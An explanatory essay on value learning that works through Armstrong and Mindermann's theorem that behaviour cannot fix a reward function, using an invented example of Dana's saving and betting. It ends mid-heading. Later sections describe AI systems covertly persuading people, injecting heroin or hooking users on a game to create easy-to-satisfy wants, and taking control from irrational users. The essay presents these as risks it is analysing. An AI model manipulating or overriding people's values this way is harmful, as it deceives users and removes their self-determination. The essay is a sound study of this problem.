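# Why behaviour alone cannot show that a person was manipulated, and what assumptions can

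## Learning values from choices that may have been influenced

Value learning is a field of artificial intelligence research in which a system infers what a person wants from what the person does. Engineers use it because they often cannot write the goal down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. Nobody knows how to score a scrambled egg from a robot's sensor readings, and a robot trained on a rough scoring rule can earn a high score while doing the task badly. People can still demonstrate the task or choose the better of two attempts, and the system can infer the goal from those demonstrations or choices.

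Some of the choices a system learns values from were made by people who were drunk, medicated, or under pressure from a friend or a salesman. The system's designers have to decide how to count those choices, and counting them like all the others is one such decision.

### From choices to a reward function

Reinforcement learning trains a program by giving it a numerical reward and letting it search for behaviour that increases that reward. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an unknown reward from known behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) sets out the problem for a learner that assumes the behaviour it observes is optimal and looks for a reward function that would make it so. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) distinguishes this from imitation. For example, an imitator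 copies a driver's steering, while an inverse reinforcement learner tries to infer the driver's goal. A system that has learned the goal can outperform the driver or cope with a road the driver never saw. For this reason, according to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), researchers often prefer a reward function to a copy of the behaviour.

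The argument relies mostly on four terms. A *demonstration* is a recorded choice or course of action from which a system learns values. Each demonstration shows part of the person's *policy*, the full description of what they do in every situation, including when someone has drugged or pressured them. The *reward function* represents numerically what the person values. The *planner* is whatever turns the reward function into the policy, including any skill, bias and error.

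The planner is easy to forget because people assume one without noticing when they judge each other. When a beginner at chess loses her queen on the fifth move, people assume that she wanted to win and played badly. A system that assumes she played well has to conclude that she wanted to lose. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lists almost exactly this case among the misreadings that reward learning can produce.

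No recording shows the planner or the reward function directly, so every method starts by assuming something about how they combine. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), most current algorithms assume that the person chooses optimally, or optimally with some noise, or by a related rule called maximum causal entropy. The noisy version goes by the name of Boltzmann rationality, and Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, write it like this:

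$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

Here U is utility (the value that the reward function assigns), and the probability of a choice c grows with the exponential of its expected utility. β measures how reliably the chooser picks the best option. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows without limit, her probability of picking the best option approaches 1.

Learning from comparisons relies on the same rule. Christiano's team showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which they preferred. One network learned to assign rewards so that differences in reward predicted these preferences, much as a gap in Elo points predicts who wins at chess. A second network learned to act in ways that earned the predicted reward. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. The team also assumed that raters answer at random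 10% of the time, since people sometimes make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious. That 10% is a small part of the planner that the designers specified by hand. Chatbot developers adopted the general method, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes its standard form, in which each response has a hidden strength and people's stated comparisons reflect those strengths with noise.

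Designers learn what people want partly by asking them. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that explicit statements of preference are informative but sparse, so designers lean on preferences they infer from behaviour. People are also not very good at stating what they want. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 people choose between lotteries 13 times and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. An agent given the 13 choices predicted 74% of each person's later choices, against 71% for an agent given the instructions, and an agent given only two choices did as well as one given the instructions. For about a quarter of the participants, though, the instructions worked better. In a dataset of 1,396 people rating chatbot responses, *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that people's general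 priorities did not predict how much weight their ratings gave to the length of an answer, but specific written requests for shorter or longer answers did.

Both studies judge a method by how well it predicts what people choose or reward. This is sensible for lotteries, but it is a weaker test of whether the system has learned what someone values. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model that predicts this person will smoke tomorrow will be right nearly every time, but it may still be wrong about what they value.

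### Dana's hundred evenings

In an invented example, Dana has £20 to spare on each of 100 evenings, and she either saves it or bets it. She saves on 63 of the 70 evenings when she is sober and on 6 of the 30 when she has been drinking.

With only two options the noisy-choice formula becomes very simple. Divide the probability of saving by the probability of betting, and what remains is

$$\frac{P(\text{save})}{P(\text{bet})} = e^{\beta\,(U_{\text{save}} - U_{\text{bet}})}$$

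When β is 1, taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives the utility gap between saving and betting as the log of the odds of saving. Dana saves nine times for every bet when sober, so her sober utility gap is ln 9, or about 2.2.

| Evenings | Saves | Bets | Odds of saving | Inferred utility gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 sober | 63 | 7 | 9.0 | 2.2 |
| 30 drinking | 6 | 24 | 0.25 | −1.4 |
| All 100 pooled | 69 | 31 | 2.2 | 0.8 |

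The gap is positive if Dana values saving more and negative if she values betting more. In models of this kind, which transport economists also use to study how people choose between car and train, only differences in utility matter and the scale is arbitrary (Transport and Mobility Laboratory, *Binary Choice*). The gap is therefore not in pounds or units of happiness, and Dana's 2.2 means something only relative to the amount of noise that setting β to 1 implies. Small samples are unlikely to explain the difference between the sober and drinking gaps, because their rough 95% intervals, 1.4 to 3.0 and −2.3 to −0.5, are far apart.

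The pooled gap of 0.8 corresponds to a person who saves on 69% of evenings. This doesn't describe Dana in either state, since she saves on 90% of sober evenings and 20% of drinking ones. It isn't the average of the two gaps either, which would be 1.1 if each evening counted equally. The pooled gap also depends heavily on how often she drinks. If she had been drinking on 60 of the 100 evenings and had behaved in each state exactly as before, the pooled record would show 48 savings and 52 bets, and the inferred gap would drop to just below zero. A system would then report that Dana slightly prefers betting, although only the number of drinking evenings had changed.

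*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this hidden context, meaning information that affects a person's choices but that the learner never receives. In its main example, a chatbot advises school students on college admissions and learns from users' ratings. The users are mostly well-off and have no interest in a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less, which harms the students who need it. The paper also proves that, given hidden context, the standard fit ranks each option by how often it beats the others on average. With two options, the one chosen more often ranks first.

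Recording whether Dana was drinking fixes the forecast, because the system can then expect her to save nine times in ten on one kind of evening and twice in ten on the other. But if the system is an assistant with access to her bank account, it still needs to know whether to act on 2.2 or −1.4, and better forecasting doesn't help with that.

The arithmetic rules out the possibility that alcohol only makes Dana careless, adding noise to her sober preferences. More noise means a lower β, which moves her choices towards an even split but never past it. If she had tossed a coin on each of the 30 drinking evenings, the chance of her betting on 24 or more of them would have been about 1 in 1,400. The standard model, with β positive, therefore implies that Dana really does value betting more when she drinks.

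Another reading is that drinking biases Dana's planner in a consistent direction without changing her values. Evans and colleagues showed that allowing for such a bias can reverse the preference inferred from the same choices. They built a planner that gives in to temptation when a treat is nearby, and applied it to a simulated diner who ended up at a doughnut shop in two episodes out of three and at a vegetarian café in the third. Their model gave a probability of 0.59 that the diner prefers the café, while a model without temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts. We can't tell from Dana's table which kind of planner she has, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that no amount of observed behaviour would settle it.

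### Influenced and manipulated

Whether drinking changed what Dana did on those evenings is a different question from whether the changed behaviour misrepresents her, but the two are easy to confuse.

The first is a causal question, and her record doesn't fully answer it. Perhaps she drinks on nights when there is football on television, with a stream of betting adverts, and would have bet on those nights anyway. Researchers could find out by giving her alcohol or a convincing substitute on randomly chosen evenings. They also run such experiments on social influence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Some participants talked with a language model that was covertly arguing for one side, and a control group read information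 cards slanted the same way. Everyone rated their opinion from 0 to 100 before and after, and then had the chance to commit money. Comparing the groups shows the effect of the conversation.

The shift does not show that the conversation manipulated anyone. The researchers named their measure "persuasive efficacy" because the shift may come from honest arguments as well as manipulative tactics. They decide whether an influence is manipulative by looking at how it works, and in particular whether it deliberately bypasses the person's capacity to reason. That is a judgement about what counts as fair influence, and they made it before collecting any data.

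An *influenced episode* is a stretch of behaviour that a drug or another party changed. Calling it influenced does not imply that the change was good or bad. A *manipulated episode* is an influenced episode that someone judges to misrepresent the person's values. This is broader than the everyday meaning of "manipulated", since it can include an evening when Dana poured her own wine and nobody meant her any harm. A system learning her values has to account for whether her behaviour that evening is good evidence of them.

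Carroll and colleagues use two examples to show that the second question doesn't reduce to the first. In one, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy material. Bob now rates this at −100, but once he has become a conspiracy theorist he rates it at +100. In the other, an AI trainer can nudge Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the sofa, to exercise. Tired Diana doesn't want the nudge, but energised Diana favours it, even for times when she is tired. The two cases have the same mathematical structure and the same numbers. Most readers will want the system to leave Bob alone, and many will want it to get Diana off the sofa. These opposite verdicts therefore depend on details of the stories that the mathematics leaves out.

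Suppose we know that the drink changed Dana's choices. Nearly everyone would then infer her values from the sober evenings alone. This is an *exclusion rule*, a rule that says which demonstrations to drop or discount before inferring values, and it changes the estimate from 0.8 to 2.2. Dana would probably agree with the rule the next morning, she is sober more often than not, and a breathalyser could pick out the evenings to drop. Each of these reasons for the rule depends on a further premise, for instance that her judgement in the morning should count for more than her judgement in the evening, or that her more common state is the truer one. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions, because nobody can deduce them from observation.

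The record doesn't supply them, because the same numbers fit a different story. In this one, Dana has social anxiety, takes medication for it on the thirty evenings, and chooses between staying in and going out. Without the medication she stays in on 63 evenings out of 70, and with it she goes out on 24 out of 30. The inferred gaps are still 2.2 and −1.4, and a drug again produced the difference, but many people would now trust the thirty evenings over the seventy. The reason for dropping those evenings in the first story and relying on them in the second comes from outside the data, and a system that learns from Dana needs to know what it is.

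## Why behaviour does not determine a person's reward

More data about a person's behaviour would not remove the difficulty. In *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, a version of their Occam's razor paper, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) suppose that the learner already knows the person's entire policy. It can predict every choice in every situation, so it would learn nothing from watching longer. It only has to split the policy into a reward function and a planner, and Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the policy doesn't determine the split.

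### The setting and the theorem

The model has a finite set of states (the situations a person can face) and a finite set of actions. A reward function R assigns a number from −1 to 1 to every combination of state and action. A policy π specifies an action for every state. A planner p maps every possible R to a policy p(R). A full description of Dana's planner would therefore include what she would have done if she had valued quite different things, which nobody can observe.

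To keep the policy short, suppose that Dana always saves when sober and always bets when drinking. A planner and a reward function are compatible if p(R) is exactly this policy. By Theorem 1, every reward function has a compatible planner:

$$\text{For every policy } \pi \text{ and reward function } R, \text{ there is a planner } p \text{ with } p(R) = \pi.$$

To prove this, let p be the planner that always returns π, so that p(R) = π for every R. The same proof works if Dana's choices are partly random, because p can return "save nine times in ten".

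Dana's record can't rule out a reward function in which she hates saving, drunk or sober, because a planner that returns "save when sober, bet when drinking" for every reward function is compatible with it. The record can rule out certain combinations of planner and reward function. If she saves whenever she is sober, she can't both prefer betting when sober and choose perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann find this pattern in the work of Evans and colleagues, who concluded in one case that either the person's choices are very noisy or the person is unaware of their own inconsistency. Evans and colleagues could still infer preferences because they considered only six planners, none of which pursued the opposite of its reward function.

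Armstrong and Mindermann see the theorem as an instance of David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. Here the person's reward function is the "ought" and their behaviour is the "is". Inferring the reward function from the behaviour requires an assumption about the planner.

### Three explanations that fit any choice

The constant planner in the proof is one of the explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate. Anyone can build these mechanically from a policy, without understanding the person. The table applies them to one choice, in which Dana is sober, has £20 and saves it.

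| Pair | Reward for saving | Reward for betting | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | 0 | 0 | Saves, whatever the rewards are |
| Greedy planner, reward for whatever she did | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Negated greedy planner, negated reward | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

All three return "save", but they have different implications for what an assistant should do with Dana's money. With the zero reward, it doesn't matter what the assistant does. With the greedy pair, the assistant should do whatever Dana would have done, including betting when she is drinking, because the reward function gives 1 to her actual choice in every state. With the negated pair, Dana gets every decision wrong, so the assistant should bet the £20 she saved.

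Opposite reward functions can also both be believable. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has to call or fold. She holds a full house that only four tens would beat, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants the money, and worked out from the cards that Bob probably has the weaker hand. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him, and took his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. In this hand the two goals are exact negatives, and both lead her to call.

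Someone who could inspect the procedure in Alice's head might be able to tell which goal she has, because the procedure for one goal evaluates the cards and the procedure for the other evaluates Bob. The theorem doesn't rule this out, since it covers only behaviour. But the inspector would need to know what each part of the procedure represents, and working that out for a human brain is itself a hard problem.

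### How badly an assistant could do

Theorem 1 does not establish whether picking the wrong reward function would matter much. Regret measures this as the gap between the best value achievable under a reward function and the value obtained.

Suppose the assistant has to either save or bet Dana's £20. One reward function gives saving 1 and betting −1, and a second gives saving −1 and betting 1. Both are compatible with everything Dana has done. If the assistant saves, its regret is 0 under the first and 1 − (−1) = 2 under the second. If it bets, the two regrets are swapped. Its worst-case regret is therefore 2 whichever it chooses, the largest possible when rewards lie between −1 and 1.

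The assistant can do better by tossing a fair coin. Its expected reward is then 0 under both reward functions, so its regret is 1 under both. No other rule guarantees a lower regret. If the assistant saves with probability q, its regret is 2(1 − q) if Dana values saving and 2q if she values betting. The two regrets add up to 2, so at least one of them is 1 or more.

The general proof also pairs each reward function with its negative. Write V for the expected total reward of a policy and V* for the best achievable total. Changing the sign of every reward changes the sign of V, so the two values of any policy cancel when added, which leaves

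$$\text{Reg}(\pi, R) + \text{Reg}(\pi, -R) = V^*_{R} + V^*_{-R}$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the policy. It equals the gap between the best and worst possible totals under R, because a policy that does best under −R does worst under R. For the R with the largest gap, any policy must have a regret of at least half that gap under either R or −R. Every policy's worst-case regret is therefore at least half the largest regret that any policy could have.

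The bound comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017). They studied robots whose reward signal may be wrong, such as a house robot that receives maximum reward in the shower because the water short-circuits its sensor. Their rewards run from 0 to 1, so they pair each reward function R with 1 − R and adjust the corruption so that the robot receives the same signal in both cases. Without further information, the robot can't tell whether the shower reward or the reward for baking cakes is false. Everitt and colleagues allow randomised policies, which the coin toss needs. Armstrong and Mindermann's model has only deterministic ones, so both policies available in Dana's single choice have a worst-case regret of 2, above the bound of 1.

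In a published conference review of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, one reviewer objected that the bound was hardly new, since the planner simply takes the place of the corruption function. That seems fair, but the important step for value learning is combining the bound with Theorem 1. Every reward function remains compatible with the policy even after the learner has seen all of it, so the observations do not lower the bound.

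Later work has similar results. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that a policy can lose at least half of the attainable value in the worst case if the set of possible reward functions is rich enough. In its example, only one of two states carries a reward, and the agent can do no better than alternate between them. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) counts errors instead of lost reward. If two possible worlds would produce the same personal archive but call for different actions, any procedure that uses only the archive has at least a 50% chance of error in one of them, however long the archive grows. Reliable statements of preference would help, but in Armstrong and Mindermann's setting Dana's statements are also part of her policy, so treating them as reliable is a further assumption.

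These are all worst-case results, so they don't imply that an assistant will usually lose half of what it could have gained. A designer who thinks it very unlikely that Dana secretly hates saving can tell the assistant to save and expect good results, but that confidence can't come from Dana's behaviour alone.

### Why the simplest explanation may be a useless one

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simplicity does not let a learner reject the odd explanations of Dana, and this argument is most of what was new in their paper. Scientists often have more than one theory that fits their data, and simplicity can help them choose. For example, infinitely many curves pass through any ten points on a graph, and people sensibly choose a smooth one over one that wiggles between the points. Simplicity also gets around many other no-free-lunch theorems, as Armstrong and Mindermann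 acknowledge.

They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Running the planner in any compatible pair on its reward function produces the person's policy, so the shortest program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy.

The degenerate pairs are barely longer than the policy's program. The indifferent pair consists of that program plus an instruction to return zero as the reward. The greedy pair needs a planner that picks the action with the highest reward, and a reward function that runs the policy's program and returns 1 if the action matches. The negated pair adds some minus signs. In the 2018 version, Armstrong and Mindermann let a constant C cover the length of each elementary step, and all three pairs come out within 4C of the policy's length. To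 use invented numbers, if Dana's policy took a million bits to write down and C were 100 bits, no degenerate pair would need more than 1,000,400 bits.

This part is proved, but the proof assumes a "reasonable" programming language, roughly one in which the elementary steps are short to write. Someone could design a language with a one-letter command for the correct account of Dana's values and biases, which would make that account very simple, but they would need to know the correct account already. The reviewer who questioned the novelty of the regret bound also pointed out that C might be large, because the same constant has to cover every step, and asked for an upper limit on it.

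The degenerate pairs are therefore close to the simplest possible. The published paper conjectures that a sensible pair is more complicated, but this doesn't follow from the simplicity of the degenerate ones. The argument for the conjecture concerns biases. Suppose the sensible account of Dana is that she values saving at 1 and betting at −1 in both states, and that alcohol interferes with her planner. Under this account, each of her choices has a score that measures how far it falls short of the best one available. The score is 0 when she is sober and −2 when she is drinking. For a real person, the list of scores would cover every situation in their life and would be very intricate. The degenerate pairs imply trivial lists, with a score of 0 everywhere for the indifferent and greedy pairs and −1 everywhere for the negated one.

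A sensible pair must therefore contain enough information to produce both the policy and the intricate list. If the list is hard to work out from the policy, the sensible pair must be longer than the degenerate ones. The reviewer called this a strong assumption without enough support, but later found the explanation in the reply convincing and raised the paper's score.

The argument still has a gap. A sensible pair could be very complicated and still be the shortest way of generating the policy, because the policy is very complicated too. Perhaps human brains contain one part that values outcomes and another that plans. The shortest program for Dana's behaviour might then run the sensible planner on the sensible reward function, and the degenerate pairs, which contain the policy's program, would be slightly longer. The proofs do not exclude this. Nobody has found a short recipe that extracts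 a person's biases from their behaviour, which is some evidence for the conjecture, though not very strong.

Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity is a poor way to distinguish a reward function from its negative. Any planner p has a counterpart, −p, that does with a reward function R what p would do with −R. Then −p with −R produces the same policy as p with R. In a reasonable language the two pairs have nearly the same complexity, and the proof of this doesn't rely on the conjecture. One program might describe Dana as maximising a list of numbers and another as minimising the same list with the signs flipped. Under the usual way of turning simplicity into probability, each extra bit halves the probability of an explanation, so if a minus sign took ten bits, the version without it would come out about a thousand times more likely. But the length of a minus sign depends on the programming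 language and isn't evidence about whether Dana likes saving.

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider other measures of simplicity. If running time counts, the greedy pair looks wasteful because its planner has to run the policy once for every available action. They show that a planner able to read the reward function's source code can find the policy inside it and run it once, which removes most of the extra running time. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help, since each degenerate pair has one half that is as simple as possible. Requiring the two halves to be about equally complex would rule out all three pairs, but one could still build an equally uninformative pair that passes the test by using the indifferent pair for some states and the greedy pair for the rest.

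### Milder ambiguities

Researchers have known since the first papers on inverse reinforcement learning that behaviour can fit several reward functions. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate the known ambiguities into two kinds, both much less serious than the one in Theorem 1.

Representational ambiguity is mostly the arbitrary choice of units already seen in Dana's utility gaps. If four states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, subtracting 1 from each and dividing by 3 gives 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. An agent that chooses optimally behaves identically with either set in every environment, so a system that confuses them won't make bad decisions as a result. Dividing by −3 would not preserve this equivalence, because it would reverse the order of the states. Amin and Singh also count the constant reward function as representational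 ambiguity. It makes every behaviour optimal, so no experiment can rule it out.

Experimental ambiguity arises because a person's behaviour in one environment gives only limited information about their reward. If Dana turns down a bet at even odds, she might dislike betting slightly or strongly. A researcher could offer her better and better odds and see when she accepts. Amin and Singh prove that a learner who can choose the environments needs only a small number of them to remove this ambiguity.

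Their proof assumes that the agent behaves optimally in each environment. Without that assumption, if Dana first accepts at odds of three to one, this might reflect how much she values saving or how badly she misjudges odds. Armstrong and Mindermann stress that, for this reason, observing the person in more environments can't resolve the ambiguity they describe. The constant planner would still fit the observations, since it can return whatever policy the researcher observed in each new environment.

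*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which ambiguities about the reward function remain even with unlimited data, for several common kinds of data including demonstrations and comparisons. It also shows how those ambiguities affect what a system can do with the inferred reward function. The analysis assumes popular models of how people choose. Once a designer has fixed such a model, the remaining ambiguity can be small or harmless. Theorem 1 applies when no model has been fixed.

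### Which assumptions are enough

People often read each other's values correctly, which is consistent with the theorem because they make their own assumptions about the planner. Researchers usually write theirs down as a short list of ways a chooser can go wrong. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) did so in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, which studies language models playing three games that set self-interest against the common good. Their planner can discount the future, look only one step ahead, choose noisily, repeat its last action or occasionally act at random. They fitted these tendencies and the models' preferences together, and predicted choices outside the fitted data better than when they assumed optimal planning. The inferred preferences also broadly matched the priorities they had written into each model's instructions.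 But none of the listed tendencies reverses a preference, so the researchers had excluded the negated explanations before they collected any data.

A list like this will always be somewhat wrong about real people. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* accepts this and examines how wrong a model of choice can be before it leads to false conclusions about the reward function. It also cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model caused large errors in the inferred reward function, and a less wrong one caused smaller errors. This is more encouraging for a designer than Theorem 1, because it suggests that improving the model of human choice is worthwhile even if no model is perfect.

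Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to make as few assumptions as possible. They first assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, which rules out planners that behave arbitrarily from one task to the next. This wasn't enough, because a person who perfectly pursues one reward function across all tasks behaves exactly like a person who perfectly avoids its negative. They therefore also assumed either that the learner already knows the person's reward function for some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

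Shah and colleagues tested these ideas on simulated agents moving around small mazes in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. The agents had various biases, such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. To build in the assumption that the agents were near-optimal, the researchers first trained a neural network to imitate an optimal agent, then had it learn the biased agents' planner and rewards together from their behaviour. A perfect planner using the inferred rewards could collect 86% of the maximum reward on average across twelve kinds of agent, but only about 3% when the researchers skipped the initial training.

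The version without the initial training nevertheless predicted better. When the researchers moved the walls but kept the rewards the same, it correctly predicted 72% of an optimal agent's moves, against 64% for the version that had started from near-optimality. Anyone choosing between them by predictive accuracy would have picked the version that had learned almost nothing about the agent's rewards.

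## Drugs and persuasion in the same formal model

A policy includes what a person does while drugged or under pressure, so any compatible pair must also account for those situations. Armstrong and Mindermann use this fact in an appendix that asks what it would mean for an AI system to replace someone's preferences. In their first example, a system shows people manipulative adverts, sees them buy the product, and may naively conclude that they really like it. Propaganda, drug injections and coercive brain surgery are more extreme cases, and the model treats them all alike.

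### A marker for overridden states

The model has two copies of every situation the person can face, marked 0 and 1. The marker affects only what the person does. At 0 she follows her ordinary policy, and at 1 she follows a policy that perfectly maximises some other reward function, Rᵃ. The system acts once, at the start, when it either leaves her alone or overrides her and picks Rᵃ. The marker never changes after that, so an override never wears off.

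Armstrong and Mindermann consider two planners and two reward functions. One planner is fully rational everywhere. The other is rational when the marker is 0, but when it is 1 the planner produces the imposed behaviour whatever the person values. The original reward function, R, doesn't depend on the marker. The "twisted" one equals R at 0 and Rᵃ at 1.

Three of the four combinations of planner and reward function fit the policy. With a rational planner and the twisted reward function, the person is still pursuing what she wants, but what she wants now depends on whether the system overrode her. With an overridden planner and the twisted reward function, the system forced her behaviour, which happens to be exactly what the twisted reward function favours. With an overridden planner and the original reward function, she wants what she always wanted, and the system has made her act against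 it. Only this last pair describes a harm. The fourth combination, a rational planner with the original reward function, doesn't fit because it predicts the same behaviour whether or not the system overrode her.

### Heroin or a feast

In the blog post *Using the (p,R) model to detect over-writing human values*, Armstrong considers a system that can either secretly inject a person with heroin or leave her alone. If it injects her, she then chooses more heroin, and if it doesn't, she chooses a massive feast.

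One reward function measures pleasure, and assigns 1 to heroin and 1/3 to the feast. Another measures enjoyment, meaning pleasure that people commonly judge to be genuine, and assigns 0 to heroin and 1/2 to the feast. The twisted reward function uses the pleasure values if the system injects her with heroin and the enjoyment values if it doesn't.

The first three rows of the table are the compatible pairs from the appendix. The post mentions the fourth briefly, without numbers. The table fills it in with the pleasure values.

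| Planner | Reward function | Value if injected | Value if left alone | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Twisted | 1 | 1/2 | Inject |
| Injection forces her to choose heroin | Twisted | 1 | 1/2 | Inject |
| Injection forces her to choose heroin | Enjoyment | 0 | 1/2 | Leave her alone |
| Lack of an injection forces her to choose the feast | Pleasure | 1 | 1/3 | Inject |

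The recommendation flips between the second and third rows, although the planner and the person's behaviour are the same. Being cautious doesn't help either, because a system loses 1/2 whether it wrongly injects her (by the enjoyment numbers) or wrongly leaves her alone (by the twisted numbers).

The fourth row reverses the story. The person is an opioid maximiser, and she is overridden when she has not been injected. After an injection she rationally takes heroin. Without one, something makes her eat a feast worth 1/3 when she could have had heroin worth 1. Nobody would believe this about heroin, but the same pair is quite believable for the version of Dana who takes medication for social anxiety, if anxiety keeps her at home on the other evenings.

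Armstrong says the model can represent an override but can't establish that one is happening. The word "endorsed" in the definition of enjoyment already involves a judgement about which pleasures count, and without that judgement the third row would not come out as a harm.

### Overriding as high regret

"Overridden" and "forced" are ordinary words, and Armstrong and Mindermann replace them with a quantity. Given a compatible pair, a system's action overrides the person's reward function if it puts her in a situation where what she does has high regret. The blog post writes the regret after an action A as

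$$V^*(R \mid A) - V^{\pi}(R \mid A)$$

This is the usual regret, counted from A onwards. In the first two rows of the table, every regret is 0. In the third row, an injected person could have had a feast worth 1/2 but takes heroin worth 0, so injecting her has a regret of 1/2. In the fourth row, leaving her alone has a regret of 2/3.

One might object that this measures a loss of rationality, and that the system hasn't changed what she wants. Armstrong replies that the two are related, because behaviour that scores badly on R will score well on some other reward function, and the system has in effect made her maximise that one. In the formal model, a single pair of planner and reward function covers both halves of the policy. Neither changes when the override happens, and the override appears as a gap between what she does and what she values.

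The same formula is supposed to separate informative adverts from manipulative ones. Suppose an advert leads a shopper to spend £40 on a blender. If her reward function gives the blender 0.6 and keeping the money 0.4, the regret is 0 and the advert gave her useful information. If it gives the blender 0.2 and keeping the money 0.4, the regret is 0.2 and the advert overrode her preferences to that extent. The purchase is the same in both cases, so the formula can sort the adverts only once someone supplies her reward function.

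The formula also misses some harms and counts some things as overriding that few people would. If a system locks someone in an empty room and she makes the best of it, her regret by the blog post's formula is 0, because the formula compares what she did only with what she could have done after the door closed. The definition also has no natural default. Suppose Dana could get 1 from her savings but gets 0.7 because she never compares accounts. If an assistant leaves her to it, her regret is 0.3, the same as if it had talked a perfect saver into a bad account. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that a system that fails to make the person perfectly rational also counts as overriding her.

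Armstrong compares this to designers who ask a system to reduce suffering, hoping it will cure diseases, and then realise they have told it to prevent the slightest negative emotion. He finds no clear way to tell a system not to make people act against their reward functions without also telling it to make them maximise those functions completely.

Carroll and colleagues use an inaction policy, under which the system does nothing, as the default for measuring influence. A system influences someone's reward function if the function develops differently than it would have under that policy. This test identifies which episodes involve influence, but not which of those involve manipulation.

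The blog post suggests a different test that handles Dana's savings better. Under this test, an action overrides a person's reward function if her behaviour afterwards would be the same whatever she valued. A bad chess player's reward function hasn't been overridden, because she would choose different moves if she wanted to lose, even if she was no good at losing either. Leaving Dana with a poor savings account isn't an override either, since she would presumably do something else with the money if she wanted to get rid of it.

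The two tests disagree about the second row of the table, where the injection forces the person to choose heroin and the twisted reward function also favours heroin. The regret is 0, but she would have chosen heroin with any reward function, so the second test counts it as an override. The second test seems closer to ordinary judgement, because most people would object to being forced even into something they wanted. But it depends on the part of her planner that nobody can observe. If Dana had the constant planner from the proof of Theorem 1, the test would count her as overridden for her whole life.

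### Gambling on an unlikely reward function

A designer might hope that it is enough for the system to consider the twisted reward function very unlikely. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it may not be. Let ε be the probability that the twisted function is correct, and suppose that the person is fully rational when left alone. Leaving her alone is then worth V* under R, because the two reward functions agree when there is no override. Overriding her is worth

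$$\varepsilon\, V^*_{R^a} + (1-\varepsilon)\, V^{\pi^a}_{R}$$

The first term is the payoff if we count the wants that the system gave her. The second is the value of the imposed behaviour, πᵃ, under her original reward function.

In an invented example, a system can either leave someone's evening alone, which is worth 0.5, or get her hooked on an undemanding phone game. The game takes only a few minutes, so the evening is still worth 0.48 by her original reward function. By the twisted reward function it is worth 1, because the game is very easy to win. If the system gives the twisted function a probability of only 5%, hooking her has an expected value of 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.48 = 0.506, which is more than the 0.5 from leaving her evening alone. Hooking her has the higher expected value whenever that probability is above about 3.8%.

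At the same 5%, the system would not inject anyone with heroin, since that would be worth 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05. The expected value is higher for influences that do the person little harm by her original values and create a want that is easy to satisfy. The system can search for such influences because it chooses Rᵃ. The calculation keeps ε fixed during this search, which is reasonable if the unlikely hypothesis is general, such as "whatever she ends up wanting is what counts".

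Armstrong and Mindermann compare the gamble to Pascal's wager, the argument that the reward for believing in God would be so large that belief is worthwhile even if God's existence is improbable. In the phone game, the prize is only twice the ordinary value of the evening, and the gamble works mainly because it requires giving up so little.

If the person is less than fully rational, the system can gain by overriding her even when it has no doubt about her values. Suppose that she gets 0.4 from an evening that could have been worth 0.5. The system is certain to gain 0.1 if it overrides her with a policy that perfectly maximises her own reward function. Milli and colleagues argued in 2017 that a robot serving human preferences should not blindly obey an irrational human. Armstrong and Mindermann call their result the darker side of that argument, since a robot that best served her preferences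 would take control away from her.

They add that the model does not yet capture "mental integrity" or "self-determination". One reason is that the original reward function ignores the marker, so it can't contain a preference against being overridden. The model therefore can't represent a person who would rather make her own mistakes. Carroll and colleagues' model can, since their Bob can object now to a future in which he is a contented conspiracy theorist.

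### An assistant that treats preferences as fixed facts

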